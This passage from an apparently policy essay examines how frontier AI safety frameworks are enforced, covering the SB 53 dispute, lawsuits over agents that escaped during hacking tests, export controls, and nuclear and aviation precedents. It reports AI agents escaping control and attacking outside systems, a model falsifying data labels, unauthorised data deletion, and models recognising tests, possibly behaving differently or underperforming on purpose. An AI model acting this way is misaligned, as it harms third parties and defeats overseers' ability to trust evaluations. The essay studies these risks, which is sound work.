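In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks, the first to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and the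 company did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

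Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also questioned the finding on autonomy, pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already had the best results in the world on tests of autonomous work. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

Even on the most favourable reading, OpenAI settled an important ambiguity in its own favour at the moment of release. It could have avoided most of the criticism by clarifying the rule beforehand. But a company may sincerely misread its own policy, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the people who wrote the clause understood it. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

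The same complaint would be harder to make under the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not attach particular safeguards to particular levels. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, follow that plan until the company changes it, and be honest about it.

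### The cases after the Hugging Face break-in

Public authorities reacted much more strongly to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but they relied mostly on older laws. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and to stop testing whether its models could carry out advanced attacks until it could show that such tests were under control.

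That last demand shows how general law can conflict with a safety framework. OpenAI's agents had escaped during a test of their hacking ability, so the attorneys general had good reason to want such tests stopped. But OpenAI needs these tests to find out whether a model has crossed its cyber threshold, and during a long pause it could have missed a dangerous model.

California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing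 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, as Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The company says it takes the problem seriously and has cooperated with the state. California disputes this in its complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

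The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state may still use SB 53, because breaking another law can count as unfair competition. One reason to prefer the older laws is that SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic harm, and nobody appears to have died or been injured in the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 may be a poor fit for the smaller failures that come before a disaster.

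The suit also blurs the line between the two kinds of document. If a company tells customers that it follows certain safety practices and does not, a state can try to treat that as deception, even if the company made the promise voluntarily. This could lead companies to keep their voluntary promises more carefully or to promise less.

Campaign groups are trying a similar approach against several companies at once. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They argue that the companies are building systems they know they cannot control, an argument that would apply even to a company that had fully followed its framework.

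Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's entry into the systems of three outside organisations.

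Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. A likely difficulty is that the Act mainly governs models that companies offer on the European market, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If the Act does not cover internal testing, when these accidents happened, the EU will have strong powers over finished models but much weaker ones over testing. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor California had announced a fine for breaking a framework.

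### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year ban on them in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered that a task force be created to challenge state laws in court, and proposed restricting federal funds for states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would replace the state laws.

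Congress has not passed a law to back AI frameworks. Barmann reported in mid-November that a comprehensive bill was still pending, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it. A tougher bill from other senators would create a permanent AI safety board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. The administration still prefers self-regulation. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies began work in the autumn on adopting a new self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had set out.

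### Early access, export controls and the dispute over licensing

The administration became more concerned about safety after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were considering an order under which companies would release such models only after they had been proven safe. The order Trump issued in June was much weaker. It invited companies to give the government access to their models before release but did not require them to. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

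On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, explains that this forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

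Lawfare's analysis argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. A company that has seen a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request. The counterargument is that the June order expressly rules out a licensing requirement and that companies do not have to apply for anything. Each side describes a different part of the system. The government has shown that it can stop a release, but it has not created the published criteria, deadlines and appeals that a licensing system would normally have.

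For AI frameworks, the missing criteria matter more than the name. The withdrawal was probably the most costly action any government had taken against a frontier developer, and it did not depend on whether Anthropic had followed its policy. The threat of law seems to have improved conduct under the content codes partly because companies knew what regulators wanted, such as faster removal of hate speech. AI developers know much less about how to avoid another export order. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

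## How far the comparison holds

Governments can now act against AI developers in ways they could not against the first signatories of the content codes, and the risks differ too. Some of these differences suggest that AI frameworks will do better than the codes did, and others suggest that they will do worse.

### What outsiders can see

Campaign groups could find and report thousands of hateful posts without a platform's permission, but outsiders need a developer's help to check its unreleased models, its training runs or its employees' use of the models. This suggests that frameworks will do worse than the codes, because evidence from outsiders is one of the two features with the best record of improving conduct.

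Some internal failures become visible, for example when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems. But the victim may hear of it late, as the Australian government did after the Medicare breach.

Unlike reporting a post to a platform, testing a model can also do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Outside testers of AI therefore need strong security of their own, which limits how many there can be.

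### Rare failures and the rule of three

In the 2022 hate speech test, companies received 3,634 notices and left up more than a third of the reported posts. That sample is large enough that the overall removal rate has a margin of error of only about 1.6 percentage points, if the notices were independent of one another. The disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent are much rarer, so the evidence will mostly consist of years without one.

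A calculation shows how little a clean record proves. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

Suppose twelve developers each follow a framework for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 36 developer-years, so the upper limit is 3/36, or about 8% a year for each developer. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the twelve would cause a catastrophe in a given year is 63%. The true risk could be far lower, but the record would be too short to establish that. To bring the limit down to 0.1% a year, the twelve would need 250 years without a catastrophe, and their models would have to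 stay equally risky throughout.

Tests can provide many more trials. OpenAI had its model Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. The company's monitor found no actions at the highest level of severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The upper limit on the rate of such actions is therefore about one in 18,000 tasks. If people gave Astra a million such tasks a day, the result would still be consistent with up to 55 of these actions a day. This assumes that the monitor misses nothing.

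Such a limit applies only to the situation tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a task in which it could falsify data labels. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper limit on its falsification rate at 0.015%. In the basic version of the task, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), eleven times that limit.

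Rarity also makes frameworks likely to do worse than the codes, because a developer with weak safeguards can look just like one with strong safeguards for years, and the public has little evidence with which to press for change. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

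Counting smaller failures helps. In the same replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions at the second-highest level, which includes deleting stored data without permission, and 73 of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's. That difference is too large to be chance, but it is harder to know whether a model that deletes less data is also less likely to cause a disaster.

### Models that recognise a test

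Platforms could sometimes tell when a hate speech test was under way, but campaign groups avoided this by running unannounced tests. Leaving a test unannounced doesn't work with an AI model that can recognise the test from its contents.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

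These scores show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 models with downloadable weights, treats recognising a test and behaving differently in it as separate questions.

If a model changes its behaviour, test results can be wrong in either direction. It might behave well because it expects to be graded, or do badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability. It might also misbehave because it thinks the situation isn't real. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

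Astra often considered whether the challenges were simulations, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. The result would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake. However, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their tasks.

Some testers now doubt their own results for this reason. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence of whether the model was aligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested less often than an earlier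 model, but Forkast quoted Apollo's warning that the awareness might only have become less visible.

Developers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI did by using real tasks from its own staff. Even then, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model voiced such suspicions, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is some evidence that Astra's improvement was real, though it can't rule out unstated suspicions.

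A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which is another reason to expect worse from frameworks than from the codes. This weakens even independent testing, because a developer can follow its framework exactly, hire good testers and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model.

### Free speech, speed and secrecy

Rules on online content can suppress lawful speech, which gave platforms a respectable reason to resist them. Fears about free speech also helped defeat Australia's misinformation bill. Most duties in AI frameworks, such as testing a model for hacking skills or encrypting its weights, don't restrict speech, though filters on what a model may say are an exception. Governments should therefore find it easier to justify enforcing AI frameworks, and these frameworks did gain legal backing sooner than the EU disinformation code did.

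But strict AI rules slow development, and governments as well as companies care about speed. A country that wants to lead in AI has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly, which probably helps explain why the US federal government has tried to limit state laws. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, because only vetted reviewers can see some of the evidence. These differences make AI laws easier to pass but harder to enforce, so they don't clearly favour either prediction.

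### Accidents that hurt the developer

Unlike most moderation failures, a severe AI accident could ruin the company that caused it and damage its rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of nuclear power, where public and regulatory backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 badly damaged the whole industry in each country. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. AI developers have a similar incentive to be careful, which is the best reason to expect frameworks to do better than the content codes.

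The incentive is weaker than it looks, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion in damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost. It may also expect a government to rescue it. Since the whole industry shares the reputational damage, each company can save money on safety while relying on the others to be careful. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did not overcome this problem.

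Good intentions don't remove the problem either. Trout cites the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful act becomes more likely as more people are able to take it independently. Suppose twelve developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is 46%.

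### Aviation and nuclear power

Because of these differences, many researchers prefer to compare AI with other dangerous technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that work on domestic AI safety rules often draws on nuclear power and aviation, including their regulators, liability rules and incident-reporting systems.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses the same two industries to defend voluntary action. It argues that industry bodies were key to improving safety in both, and that similar bodies could draw on AI companies' expertise without burdening them excessively. It addresses its recommendations to national regulators and to two such groups, the Frontier Model Forum and a consortium set up around the US government's AI safety institute.

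In American aviation, industry, labour and government groups formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997. Gizmodo reports that the team studied data and reports to find hazards before they caused accidents, and agreed early on not to compete over safety. According to its *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout*, the US aviation regulator still meets airlines through the team and uses a shared system to analyse safety data.

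American nuclear operators went further by inspecting one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its staff monitor data from plants, visit the plants periodically, grade them and spread good practices. The head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

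### Why peer inspection worked

INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but insurance and regulation reinforce it. Operators must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. The public regulator can revoke a plant's licence. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator. The table compares the conditions behind INPO's success with those of AI developers.

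| Condition | American nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| A shared reputation | One accident hurt them all | Probably, though no disaster has tested it |
| Safety that saves money | A simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million | Partly, since customers want reliable models but gain less from safeguards against misuse |
| Inspectors with good access | Regular visits and continuous data | Some outside reviews, mostly by agreement |
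| A cost for staying out | No cover from the industry's insurer | None comparable |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes, by revoking a licence | Partly, through EU powers over models and US export controls |
| Little competition | Yes | No |
| Agreed measures of safety | Largely | No |

AI developers meet at best about half of these conditions, and several of those only in part. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum may be the beginning of an INPO for AI but has "a very long way to go". He proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer that could also police them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in this solution. He acknowledges that the Three Mile Island accident happened even though the plant's operators already had liability insurance from another insurer.

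Competition may be less of an obstacle than the nuclear case suggests. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that airlines compete much more than nuclear operators do and have very thin profit margins, yet still share safety data. But a public authority certifies aircraft, and European law requires companies to report safety incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a 2026 paper that also uses aviation as a model, warns that AI abilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about whether an aircraft is airworthy.

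New reactor companies offer a closer comparison with AI developers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Many of the new reactor companies come from Silicon Valley, and an industry consultant told him that such businesses question any cost that doesn't add directly to profit. Others may join later, since many have yet to build anything and INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors. Still, their hesitation suggests that the shared fear behind INPO's creation is harder to pass on to companies that did not live through the accident.

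### Which precedents fit better

The case for comparing AI to aviation and nuclear power is that the kinds of harm are similar. Both industries had to use expert knowledge that outsiders lacked to prevent rare disasters, and they learned to study small failures instead of waiting for large ones. A 1998 MIT study cited by Camacho found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns at nuclear plants. Content codes offer little guidance on preventing rare disasters.

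The case for using the content codes is that power is held in a similar way under AI frameworks, since in both cases companies wrote most of their own rules, released products without a licence and supplied most of the evidence about themselves. The research on voluntary codes also includes many failures, whereas Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which voluntary bodies had helped, so their cases can show that such bodies sometimes work but not how often. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found that developers of powerful technologies rarely try to govern themselves, so there are few cases to choose from.

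The content codes are the better guide to what developers will do under present conditions, because incentives and outside pressure affect conduct more directly than the type of harm does. Aviation and nuclear power are more useful for deciding what to change. They also show that voluntary bodies need public authority behind them. The US nuclear regulator and INPO work so closely that they jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. But the regulator now plans to reduce its inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If the threat of stricter regulation helps keep that culture strong, as Trout's sources argue, the cuts could weaken it.

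Timing is the least encouraging part of the nuclear precedent. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) recounts that the industry created INPO after Three Mile Island and its international counterpart after Chernobyl. Trout argues that AI companies could act before a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in gave them a warning that did relatively little harm, but it is too early to know whether their work on President Trump's self-regulatory framework will lead to anything like INPO's inspections.
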